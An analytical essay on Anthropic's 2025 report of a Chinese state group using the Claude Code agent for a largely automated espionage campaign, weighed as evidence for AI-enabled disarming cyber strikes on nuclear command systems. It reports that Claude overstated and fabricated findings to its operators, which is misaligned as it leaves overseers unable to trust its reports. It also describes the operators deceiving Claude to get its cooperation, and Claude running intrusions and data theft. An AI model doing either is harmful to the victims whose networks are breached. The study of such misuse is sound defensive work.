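# Anthropic's 2025 report of a Chinese espionage campaign run largely by AI, read as evidence for a disarming cyber strike

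## What a disarming first strike is, and why a spying campaign entered the debate

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on organisations in several countries. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September and labelled the group GTG-1002. According to the company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, by the company's estimate. Anthropic closed the accounts, notified organisations and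 authorities, and called the campaign the first documented large cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention.

Claude Code is an AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools over many steps and chooses each step based on the result of the last. An agent can run a network scanner for a hacker, read the output and decide what to try next, while a chatbot can only explain how the scanner works. Anthropic wrote in its shorter account of the campaign that the features of AI models on which the attack relied had been missing or much less developed a year earlier.

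Anthropic describes the group's aim as collecting intelligence, and nothing in its account concerns nuclear weapons. The link to nuclear strategy comes from an earlier conjecture. In March 2025 Jim Mitre, a vice president of the research institute RAND, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In his written testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) warned that AGI might find and exploit holes in an enemy's cyber defences so well that its owner could carry out "a splendid first cyber strike". He meant only a strike that would prevent the victim from retaliating with a *cyber* strike of its own. In a bolder version of the idea, the victim loses the ability to fire its nuclear missiles.

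Eight months after that testimony, Anthropic reported that an AI agent had done most of the work in real break-ins, and it was reasonable to ask whether the conjecture was any closer to coming true. Eleven days after the report, on 24 November 2025, Rodriguez recorded an interview on AI and nuclear deterrence for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and covers risks from AI. Rodriguez remarked that AI already seemed to be having a big effect in hacking, unlike in submarine tracking or missile defence. The guests were Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment. Their account of deterrence is a good place to start.

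### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from acting by convincing it that success is too difficult or uncertain, or that the punishment would outweigh the gain. Nuclear powers deter each other mainly through the threat of punishment, which depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a first strike. If both sides have it, attacking first is suicidal. A disarming first strike removes the rival's ability to retaliate before the rival can use it.

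How much of an arsenal would survive a first strike therefore matters much more than how large it is to begin with. States protect their arsenals in different ways. The United States spreads its weapons among hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that keep moving. An attacker can miss very little. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, Winter-Levy notes, so one that escapes is probably enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

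The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can push Russia only so far on matters Russia considers vital, because pushing further risks nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if deterrence survives AGI, the first country to build AGI will not "rule the world". If AGI undermines deterrence, they argue, countries will take dangerous measures to keep their ability to retaliate, and peace will lose one of its main supports if those measures fail.

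Lalwani and Winter-Levy list three ways to defeat a second strike. One is to destroy the whole arsenal in what strategists call a splendid first strike, the phrase that Mitre adapted. The attacker has to find every submarine and mobile launcher and hit them at nearly the same moment as the silos. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists another requirement first, which is overcoming launch on warning. Under this policy, which many nuclear states have, a state fires back on sensor data before the first enemy warhead lands. An attacker therefore needs weapons that arrive very fast or some way to switch off the warning.

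Another way is to leave the weapons alone and disable nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that carry warnings to leaders and launch orders to crews. A missile crew that never receives an order may be as harmless, for the hours that matter, as one whose missile has been destroyed. The United States has more than 150 of these systems, including satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, early-warning radars, fixed and mobile command centres, and the ground and space links that join them. Some definitions of a second strike include NC3. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* describes second-strike capability as the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, with the response directed through whatever NC3 survives.

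The remaining way is to intercept the retaliation in flight. A defence has to track possibly hundreds of missiles moving at twenty times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, all in under thirty minutes. Decoys often cost much less than the interceptors fired at them.

Hacking is mainly relevant to NC3, which consists of sensors, computers and the links between them, all of which hackers routinely attack. Winter-Levy calls hacking the most plausible route by which AI could threaten NC3, but doubts that it would be decisive. Hacking does less to help an attacker find submarines, which are hard to detect because the ocean is vast and noisy and seawater stops radar almost completely, though an intruder might read the systems that a navy uses to track and contact its own submarines. Intercepting missiles depends mostly on physics and money. The weapons themselves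 are hard to hack because, as Goldstein and Salib point out, no network connects them; the systems that transmit launch orders may be more exposed. An attacker might also tamper with computer chips before they go into missiles. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, treats this as the most dangerous kind of attack on weapons but also as extraordinarily difficult, since it means infiltrating suppliers over many years.

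Even within NC3 the targets differ greatly, and *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* compares them by their place in the network. Modern warning systems draw on many varied sensors, so disabling one achieves little, and disabling many would require a separate flaw and a separate way in for each. The data-processing centres, and above all the command posts that issue orders, are few, and losing some could bring down much of the system. But the command posts are also the hardest targets to reach, because an attacker would have to tap fibre-optic cable on the rival's own soil or break into encrypted radio and satellite links.

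"Disarming cyber strike" can also mean two things. In the strict sense, hacking alone leaves the rival unable to retaliate. In a looser sense, hacking delays the rival's response while the attacker's missiles destroy the weapons. The hackers need to achieve less in the looser version, perhaps an hour of confusion, but the attacker must still find the arsenal and destroy it with missiles.

### Spying and sabotage

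GTG-1002 copied information, whereas a disarming strike would have to stop machines from working. The word "cyberattack" covers both, which causes much confusion.

Owens, Dam and Lin, who edited a National Research Council report on the subject in 2009, distinguish cyber espionage, which they call cyberexploitation, from disruptive cyber attack. A spy enters a network to gather information, preferably with as little disturbance as possible, while an attacker enters to alter, degrade or destroy the system or whatever it controls. Both need a vulnerability, access to it, and a payload, which is whatever the intruder's software does once inside. Technically, only the payload differs. A spy with an administrator's password on a power company's network has already done a good part of a saboteur's work, and the company may be unable to tell whether the intruder is a spy or a saboteur.

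This has happened on a large scale. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners reported in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The group renewed its stolen passwords from time to time and otherwise did very little, which is unusual for espionage. In one confirmed case it had reached a control system and was in a position to move to a second. The agencies concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, Gabbard (2026) told a House committee that China, Russia and others break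 into networks both to collect intelligence and to "create options for future disruption", a dual use of access that American intelligence now treats as routine.

Anthropic found signs that, in the 2025 campaign, GTG-1002 handed lasting access to other teams once it had the information it wanted. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so its report doesn't cover what those teams did next. They may have continued spying or kept the access for later sabotage, though the campaign offers no evidence that sabotage took place.

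The phrase "only the payload differs" can mislead, though, because the payload may be the hardest part. Owens and colleagues themselves observe that the effects of cyber weapons are more uncertain than those of bombs and missiles. A spy can tolerate that uncertainty, because a campaign that fails against most of thirty targets still yields some intelligence. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power fails if even one submarine can still fire.

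Access also varies in difficulty, partly because of zero-days and air gaps. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not know about, so no fix exists and even a diligent defender is vulnerable. Volt Typhoon used both zero-days and known flaws, mostly in equipment that faces the internet, such as routers and firewalls. An air gap separates a system from the internet and other outside networks. It blocks what Owens and colleagues call remote access, the method GTG-1002 used. It does not block close access, in which an agent on the spot or a supplier plants hardware or software in the target system, possibly years before anyone activates it. An AI agent could write the software for such an operation, but a person or a product would still have to carry it across the gap.

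### What would count as evidence

What would have to be true of the 2025 campaign for it to be evidence that a disarming cyber strike is feasible?

Successful hacking does not do so automatically. An event supports a hypothesis only if the event is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts this in terms of odds:

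odds after the campaign = odds before × (probability of the campaign if a disarming strike is feasible ÷ probability of the campaign if it is not)

Even if no hacker could reach NC3, companies and government offices would still have flawed systems on the internet, and a capable AI agent would still get into some of them. The campaign is therefore nearly as likely if disarming strikes are impossible as if they are possible, so the fraction is close to one and the campaign barely changes the odds that such a strike is possible.

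The campaign could matter more as support for one of several conditions that a disarming cyber strike would have to meet. AI agents must be able to run intrusions well and largely by themselves. They must be able to do so against networks far better guarded than a typical company's, including some behind air gaps. Their access must allow them to disable equipment as well as copy files. All of this must work at the chosen hour, across enough of NC3 at once, without alerting the victim beforehand. And the victim must not have already used AI to fix the vulnerabilities the attack depends on.

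Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a one in two chance that AI agents can run intrusions well and, if they can, a one in a hundred chance that everything else in the chain holds. The chance that a strike is feasible is then one in two hundred. If the 2025 campaign proved that AI agents can run intrusions well, that chance would double to one in a hundred, and a feasible strike would still be very unlikely. Someone who already believed that NC3 was very vulnerable would reach a much higher estimate from the same campaign, but most of the difference would come from that earlier belief.

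The evidence comes from several sources, each of which covers only part of the chain. Anthropic's records show what the operators asked Claude to do and how much of it Claude did between human approvals. Outside checks can show whether anyone else saw the same intruders. These checks depend heavily on indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that let other organisations search their own systems for the same attacker. The agencies that exposed Volt Typhoon released a downloadable set of these indicators with their warning.

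In controlled tests, testers place an AI agent in a practice network they built, so they know exactly what it achieved and how much help it had. These tests are weaker evidence of how it would do against alert defenders in a network nobody has mapped for it. Intrusions observed since the 2025 campaign can show whether it was a one-off or an early case of something common; Anthropic published a further report on the misuse of its models in September 2026. Strategic theory covers matters that intrusion logs don't record, such as how much of an arsenal a state must neutralise and how certain its leaders must be before they would try. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, also in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that AI's effect on stability between nuclear powers will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. Such theory can identify what an attacker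 would need, but not how well any particular country has protected its launch orders, which the people who know keep secret.

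## The company's own records: how the operation ran and what its figures measure

Anthropic found the 2025 campaign through the automated checks it runs for misuse of Claude by its customers, which include classifiers that look for hacking. In mid-September 2025 one of these checks raised an alarm, and staff then investigated by hand. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives that the alarm came within two weeks of the hackers' first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Over the following ten days Anthropic worked out how far the operation reached and closed accounts as it found them. The hacking that Anthropic recorded therefore lasted about three and a half weeks at most. The hackers used Claude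 through accounts, as any customer would, and did not break into Anthropic itself.

### How the operation ran

To attack thirty organisations at once, the group had to build software around Claude Code. Anthropic calls this software a framework. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* that Claude Code could not have run such an operation without it.

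The framework broke each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude, which Anthropic calls sub-agents. The framework tracked how far each intrusion had got, gathered the results and used them to shape the next request. An operator could leave an intrusion and return days later without piecing together what had happened. The operators got Claude to cooperate by deceiving it about the purpose of the work.

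The sub-agents used other programs through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside software. These programs let them run commands on remote machines, operate a web browser, examine code and confirm that an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) had worked. Nearly all of the hacking programs were open-source tools that security professionals use for legitimate testing, such as network scanners and password crackers. Most of the group's own programming connected these tools to Claude. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*) that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and took a lot of human labour.

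Graham testified that the campaign produced no attack techniques unknown to security specialists. The group organised known methods so that a few people could use them against many targets at once. This helps less against a network whose defenders have already closed off those methods, as NC3's defenders presumably try to do.

Anthropic divides each intrusion into six phases, beginning with a human operator who entered a target. Claude played almost no part at this stage.

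During reconnaissance, Claude catalogued the target's systems, studied how they checked users' identities and noted possible weaknesses. It worked on several targets at once and kept a separate record for each. In one successful break-in, it listed the services running inside the victim's network, mapped the whole network and picked out the most valuable systems, including databases. Elsewhere it listed hundreds of services. The operators assigned these tasks but did not guide Claude through them.

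Claude then looked for a flaw it could use. In Anthropic's example, it identified a flaw of a familiar type, researched how to exploit it, wrote and tested the code, and prepared a report for the operator. It then waited until a human approved the attack.

Once inside, Claude collected passwords and digital certificates and tried them on other systems to learn which ones each credential opened. Security specialists call this spread between systems "lateral movement". Humans reviewed the credentials, authorised their use and decided whether Claude could enter particularly sensitive systems.

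Claude had the most freedom in collecting data. At one technology company it searched databases, extracted records, picked out proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value, work an intelligence service would otherwise give to analysts. A human then approved the final selection.

Anthropic counts documentation as the last phase, though it ran alongside all the others. Claude kept organised files on the services it had found, the credentials it had stolen and the methods it had tried, so that one operator could take over from another. Anthropic writes that evidence suggests other teams later received access to victims' networks, but does not describe that evidence. The files would have been just as useful to such teams.

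### What the humans approved

Anthropic's shorter account of the campaign gives perhaps four to six approval points per intrusion. The most important ones, according to the full report, were moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and deciding which data to take and keep. In The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025), Klein described operators who corrected Claude's work as well as authorising it. He said they told Claude to continue or not to continue, thanked it for information, and sometimes told it that a result looked wrong and asked whether it was sure.

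This was still much less supervision than Anthropic had seen before. In an earlier case, which the company identified in June 2025 and called "vibe hacking", humans directed the operation throughout.

The approval points did not cover every serious act, however. Anthropic describes one break-in and one database theft in detail, and in both, Claude did something intrusive before a human looked at its results. In the break-in, it tested its exploit and confirmed that it worked before the operator approved its use. In the database theft, it created a hidden user account that would let the group return later, and it downloaded the data. The operator then reviewed the findings and approved what the group would finally take. The humans decided when an attack moved to a new stage, and Claude had a good deal of discretion within each stage.

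Anthropic also writes that the framework "autonomously progressed" from reconnaissance to the removal of data. This fits the approval points if the software moved an attack to its next stage once a human had agreed, but the wording makes the framework sound more independent than it was.

In Anthropic's two examples, a human review took between 2 and 20 minutes. If all thirty targets had gone through the full four to six approval points, there would have been 120 to 180 reviews, taking between 4 and 60 hours in total. The true total should be lower, because most intrusions failed and probably never reached the later approval points. One person could do this in the time available, which fits Graham's preliminary estimate that the group used Claude to do the work of a ten-person team under a single human operator.

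The group's working hours may also bear on how independent Claude was. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, and Graham testified that the operators also took lunch breaks. Both men offered these habits as signs that the operators were Chinese. In the longer of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for up to six hours between reviews, so it could easily have carried on through lunch and into the evening. Neither man's statement makes clear whether Claude also stopped at lunchtime or whether the pattern describes only when humans typed instructions, in which case it tells us nothing about Claude. If Claude did stop, the operation depended on people being at their desks more than the autonomy share suggests.

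### Percent of what?

Anthropic has described its best-known figure, the autonomy share of 80 to 90 percent, in several ways. In the full report it is a share of "all tactical work", with humans supplying the remaining 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". In the shorter account it is a share of the campaign. Graham described it to Congress as a share of the work that had previously required humans in his spoken statement, and as a share of the campaign's tasks in his written statement.

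Attempts, computer time, completed tasks and important decisions are different quantities, and one can be large while the others are small. If Claude tries a stolen password on a hundred systems, it makes at least a hundred attempts, but it uses only a few minutes of computer time, completes one task and may make no important decisions.

Anthropic estimated the figure and did not count it directly. It writes that it analysed the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. Requests to Claude arrived faster than a person could have typed them. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out as text, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material itself and not writing explanations for a human. Both observations are good evidence that humans did not direct each step. But turning either into a percentage requires further assumptions, and Anthropic has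 not published any.

The company also corrected its first statement about speed. In its shorter account, Anthropic originally wrote that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second". A day later it changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which matches the full report. The original rate was roughly a thousand times higher. At that rate, 3,000 requests would take a second or so, but at three requests per second they take about 17 minutes.

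The corrected rate of several requests per second still supports the inference about autonomy, since nobody could type that fast for long, but it is less impressive. Ordinary network scanners have sent many requests per second for decades without AI. The group also ran many instances of Claude in parallel. With a hypothetical thirty running at once, three requests per second would be one every ten seconds from each. The rate also doesn't show whether Claude chose the next step or the framework followed a fixed sequence that a human had programmed.

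The two examples in the full report allow a more concrete check, because Anthropic gives times for both. In the break-in, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the human for 2 to 10 minutes. In the database theft, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the human for 5 to 20 minutes. The human share of clock time is then:

human share = human minutes ÷ (human minutes + Claude's minutes)

For the break-in, the human share of the working time is lowest, at 0.8 percent (2 ÷ 242), if people spent 2 minutes and Claude worked for 4 hours. It is highest, at 14 percent (10 ÷ 70), if people spent 10 minutes and Claude worked for 1 hour. The range for the database theft is 1.4 to 14 percent. If short reviews went with short jobs and long reviews with long ones, the human share was about 3 to 5 percent in both examples, well below the 10 to 20 percent that Anthropic reports for the whole campaign.

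Another way to calculate Claude's share of the work is to count the steps that Anthropic lists. For the break-in, it lists fourteen actions by Claude and two by the human, who reviewed the findings and approved the attack. For the database theft, it lists nine by Claude and two by the human. Claude's share is 88 percent of the first list and 82 percent of the second, both within Anthropic's range. This may be a coincidence, since the lists are summaries and the steps vary greatly in size, but it fits Graham's written description of the figure as a share of tasks.

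| What is counted | Human share | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's overall estimate | 10–20% | 80–90% |
| Clock time in the break-in | 0.8–14% | 86–99% |
| Clock time in the database theft | 1.4–14% | 86–99% |
| Listed steps in the break-in | 2 of 16 (12%) | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Listed steps in the database theft | 2 of 11 (18%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Decisions to escalate | All | None |

The last row matters most for judging whether AI agents can run intrusions by themselves. The humans spent only a few minutes at a time on the campaign, but they made every decision to escalate, so the campaign, as it was run, depended on their approval. Their small share of the work does not mean that their part would be easy to automate. The group may have left those decisions to people because Claude made them badly, or because a state intelligence service wants its own officers to decide whom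 it attacks. The records do not show which reason applied, and the two have very different implications for how soon an agent could do without the human.

The autonomy share is more useful as a measure of labour saved. If humans do 10 to 20 percent of the work and supervising Claude takes no extra time, each operator can do five to ten times as much as before. Graham's ten-person team matches the upper end of that range. Klein also estimated about ten people, and concluded that the operator "is able to scale themselves fairly dramatically" while remaining necessary. This would greatly help a state that is short of skilled hackers, but it would do less for one that already employs thousands, unless the number of people was what limited it. That may not be the limit for the hardest targets.

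### A handful out of roughly thirty

Anthropic has never published an exact number of confirmed compromises. The full report puts the number at "a handful" and the shorter account at "a small number of cases", and Graham told Congress that most of the attempts had failed. The Wall Street Journal gave the most specific figure, reporting as many as four successful intrusions, some of which yielded sensitive information. Anthropic told the newspaper that the US government was not a victim, but would not comment on whether the government had been a target.

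Four out of thirty is 13 percent. With so few cases, chance alone could have moved the result a long way. A common way of expressing this is a 95 percent confidence interval, which gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Wilson's formula, which suits small samples, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 4/30, n is the 30 targets, and z is 1.96, the value for 95 percent confidence. The interval runs from about 5 to 30 percent. So even if the campaign had been a fair test, its results would be consistent with an agent that succeeds against one target in twenty or one that succeeds against almost one in three.

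The formula assumes thirty independent attempts of the same kind, and these attempts did not meet that assumption. The operators picked the targets. They may have picked organisations with valuable secrets, which tend to be better defended, or ones they already suspected were vulnerable. Since Anthropic has not described the victims' defences, there is no way to tell whether four successes is a good result or a poor one. All the attempts also relied on the same framework and operators, so one weakness that several victims shared could account for more than one success.

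Anthropic interrupted the campaign, so some targets counted as failures may be ones the group had only begun to work on. With another month, it might have got into more of them. But thirty targets could also mean far more than thirty attempts, since a large company has thousands of systems and an agent may try hundreds of them before it finds a way in or gives up. The success rate per attempt would then be far lower than 13 percent.

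The count also includes only the intrusions that Anthropic could confirm. If the group used accounts that the company never found, there may have been other victims. Nobody knows how a team of human hackers would have done against the same organisations in the same few weeks, so nobody can say how much Claude added. The safest reading is that an AI agent under light supervision got into a few real organisations. That shows it is possible, but not how often it works, and still less how often it would work against networks with no internet connection.

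Anthropic staff later wrote, in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), that the group had compromised "government and critical infrastructure targets" in several countries. The original report had included government agencies among the confirmed victims but had not used the phrase "critical infrastructure" to describe any of them. The phrase makes the victims sound more important, because it suggests power stations and water systems to most readers. But the American government also counts banks, chemical plants and information technology companies as critical infrastructure, and all three appear to have been on the group's list of targets from the start. The phrase is therefore no reason to think that Claude reached the controls of a power grid.

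### False findings

Claude often gave its operators false information. It reported obtaining credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that it sometimes claimed to have got into an internal system when it had not. False findings of this kind, also called hallucinations, are a familiar fault of language models in every field.

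Accounts differ on how often Claude exaggerated or invented results. In the full report, Anthropic writes that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". The shorter account mentions only occasional hallucinations, while Graham testified that they were frequent. No one at Anthropic has published a rate. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, complained at the time that the rate was among the details defenders most needed.

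The false findings slowed the operators down, because they had to check everything that Claude claimed. According to Graham, this limited the operation's effectiveness, and Anthropic describes it as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The need for so much checking is a little hard to reconcile with reviews as short as 2 minutes, which is too little time to check several hours' work carefully. The times in the examples may leave out checking that the operators did elsewhere, the operators may have accepted a lot of errors, or the framework may have caught many of them automatically.

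The last explanation is plausible for some kinds of error. A program can test a password by trying to log in with it, and the framework included a tool for confirming that an exploit had worked. These checks take little computation and need no human. Judging whether a document is secret or has been on a company's website for years is much harder to automate, because it depends on knowledge from outside the victim's network. Better software could remove much of the need for human review if most of the errors were testable, but if most were errors of judgement, the group would have to wait for a better model.

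False findings also make the autonomy share harder to interpret. Anthropic estimated Claude's share of all the work, useful or not, so an hour Claude spent pursuing a useless credential presumably counted towards the 80 to 90 percent. An agent that made more mistakes would generate more requests and more hours of activity, and so could seem more autonomous. Claude's share of the useful work may have been lower than 80 percent, or it may have been higher if the operators wasted just as much of their own time. The published figures do not allow a correction.

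Most of these errors are only a nuisance to a spy, who can try another password when one fails. An attacker who wrongly believed that a rival's launch systems were disabled would be in much greater danger.

### What Anthropic could see and what it could not

A company that runs an AI model over the internet can see unusually well what its customers do with it, because the results an agent reads between steps have to pass through the company's computers. Anthropic could in principle read the operators' instructions, Claude's commands, their output, the stolen data Claude analysed and the files it wrote about its progress. Its investigators could therefore check Claude's reports against the output of its commands. This is probably how they identified some of the false findings, and it makes their count of compromises more trustworthy than a count based only on Claude's reports.

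The record was hard to read because the group divided its work among many accounts and hid where its traffic came from. Investigators had to connect fragments that looked harmless individually, and they could analyse only the accounts they identified. Anthropic's staff used Claude extensively to process the large amount of data.

The bigger limitation is that Anthropic could not see what the group did without Claude. It could not watch the operators write the framework, choose the targets or discuss the stolen documents among themselves, and its logs would not include any hacking they did by hand or with another company's model. The total of which Claude did 80 to 90 percent therefore leaves out all of this work, unless Anthropic made some allowance for it that it has not described.

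Work missing from the logs could make Claude's share of the operation much smaller. Suppose the logs showed 100 hours' worth of work, of which Claude had done 85. If the group's members had spent another 50 hours on tasks that left no trace in the logs, Claude's share of the whole operation would be 85 out of 150, or 57 percent. These numbers are invented, but Klein's remark that the framework was the hardest part to build suggests that the missing work was substantial. But the group had to build the framework only once. Over a longer campaign, or a second one, the hours spent building it would be spread across many more intrusions, and Claude's share would move back towards the figure in the logs. If the group had also used other AI models, the total share done by AI would be higher than Claude's.

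Anthropic writes that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior" across the most advanced AI models. This is a reasonable guess, since several companies had models with similar abilities at the time, but Anthropic cannot confirm it from logs of Claude's activity.

Later publications have added detail from the same records, but no new source of evidence. Guru and colleagues compared GTG-1002 with other malicious users, drawing on 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted each user's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides hacking into broad aims, called tactics, and the techniques used to achieve them. GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics, while the median user had used 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues think the group stood out because its framework linked the steps into a continuous operation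 that Claude could carry out largely by itself. The range of things it asked Claude to do did not set it apart, since several users whom Anthropic rated as low-risk had used more than 30 techniques.

Guru and colleagues also gave GTG-1002 a risk score of 100, the highest possible. The score adds together how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the harm that followed or could have followed. It does not measure how well the attack worked, and they state that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. Only 54 of the 832 users in their study, or 6.5 percent, had used Claude for lateral movement. Most of the others wanted help with preparation, such as writing malicious software. Using an agent to operate inside a victim's network, as GTG-1002 did, was still unusual among the misuse that Anthropic caught and could analyse in detail.

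The MITRE catalogue's entry on the campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, breaks the operation down by technique. Nearly every line in it cites Anthropic's report, so it is not independent confirmation.

The victims have records that Anthropic lacks. Their logs could show how the intruders got in, whether any alarm went off, how much data left the network and whether the hidden accounts are still there. They could also show whether a system that Claude entered was a decoy. Some organisations set up decoy servers to attract hackers, and these can look real both to an agent and to anyone reading the agent's logs. Anthropic has not disclosed which companies and governments were the victims.

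## Outside checks: missing indicators, attribution and the company's replies

Outsiders had little to judge the campaign by except Anthropic's own account, and many security researchers criticized that account. Some called the report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), while others thought Anthropic had exaggerated a real incident. The critics' main complaints were that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, blamed China without giving its reasons, overstated how much the AI did by itself, and stood to gain from the story.

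These complaints, if correct, would affect different conclusions. Publishing indicators would help defenders and let outsiders check that the break-ins happened. A mistaken attribution would mean that someone else was responsible, but it would hardly change the evidence about what Claude can do. A company's interest in a story is a good reason to want a second source, but it doesn't make the story false. Only the complaint about autonomy bears directly on whether AI agents can run intrusions largely by themselves, which is the one condition for a disarming cyber strike that the campaign might help establish.

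### The missing indicators

Investigators who report an intrusion usually publish indicators of compromise. Murray (2025), of the University of Melbourne, pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that Anthropic did not, so defenders could not tell whether the group had also reached them. Murray contrasted this with the detailed indicators in a recent warning that American and allied agencies issued about Chinese state hackers.

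Other specialists wanted more than addresses. One, who writes as djnn, asked in comments quoted by the technology news site The Stack which tools the group had used, what it had taken and how a response team could recognise an AI agent in its network. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published indicators with its report on another suspected Chinese group that used language models. The omission is harder to excuse because Anthropic wrote that it was sharing the case to help others strengthen their defences.

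Klein replied in his CyberScoop interview that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to give them to the general public. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the recipients included other leading AI developers.

Private sharing helps organisations that have an agreement with Anthropic, but not a chemical manufacturer without one, unless Anthropic notified it directly as a victim. Investigators sometimes keep indicators private because attackers who see the list will switch to new servers, but Klein's published remarks don't mention this, and Volexity and the agencies published their indicators anyway. Anthropic included indicators with its September 2026 report on misuse, so it evidently has no fixed rule against publishing them.

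Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted in many news stories, suspected that Anthropic had left the indicators out because they would have shown how ordinary the attack was and how easily existing security products could detect it. But Anthropic had already written that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, so leaving out the indicators would have done little to hide how ordinary the attack was. And if existing products do catch those tools, publishing the tools' file fingerprints would have added little protection. The addresses of the group's servers would have been more useful, because they could have led to victims that Anthropic missed.

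Indicators would also prove less than some critics implied. A match would show that the same servers had reached a second network, which would be good evidence that the campaign was real, but it would not show whether Claude or a person had chosen the commands. To check how much of the work Claude did on its own, outsiders would need the operators' instructions and Claude's logs, which probably contain stolen data and a fairly detailed guide to breaking into the victims' networks. Anthropic could show these to a few trusted reviewers without publishing them, but it has not announced any such review.

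### The attribution to China

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but gave no grounds for this in either its full report or its shorter account. In Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, praised the company's openness and asked how it had identified the attacker. Attribution is difficult even for governments, and a company that sees only activity on its own product has less evidence than an intelligence agency.

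A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that China does not support hacking, according to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Fox Business carried a sharper Chinese statement accusing the United States of using cybersecurity to smear China. Both statements are weak evidence, because China would issue such a denial whether or not it was responsible.

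Anthropic gave its reasons for the attribution later and in pieces. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets were ones the Chinese Ministry of State Security would want. He added that he could not reveal everything. A month later Graham gave Congress similar reasons, citing the network the group used to disguise its traffic, its choice of targets, and operators who kept Chinese working hours and national holidays.

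The overlap in infrastructure would be the strongest of this evidence if outsiders could examine it, but they would need the unpublished indicators to do so. The choice of targets is weaker evidence, because nearly every intelligence service and many criminals go after large technology companies, banks and government agencies. Working hours are weaker still, because China shares a time zone with Taiwan, the Philippines, Singapore and Western Australia, and hackers who want to look Chinese can work Chinese hours.

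The holidays are also hard to match to the published dates. The confirmed hacking all took place around September 2025, and China had no public holidays between early June and 1 October that year. The operators may have used Claude for preparation well before the hacking, or paused for something other than a public holiday, such as the military parade in Beijing on 3 September. Neither Klein nor Graham named the holiday, so it is weak evidence unless someone identifies it.

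Some people found it strange that Chinese spies would use Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group could build its own system privately, and that a big American AI company was likely to notice the misuse. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be caught, to show Washington that China could do what everyone feared. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why China's hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in the AI race.

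There are simpler explanations. Graham testified that the group used an American model because American models were the best available, and he credited their lead to American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* says that many Chinese state hackers work for what are in effect businesses, which break into organisations widely and sell what they find to government and commercial customers. Such a business would want to save labour and might accept some risk of exposure. The group also took a lot of trouble to hide, which would be odd if it wanted publicity.

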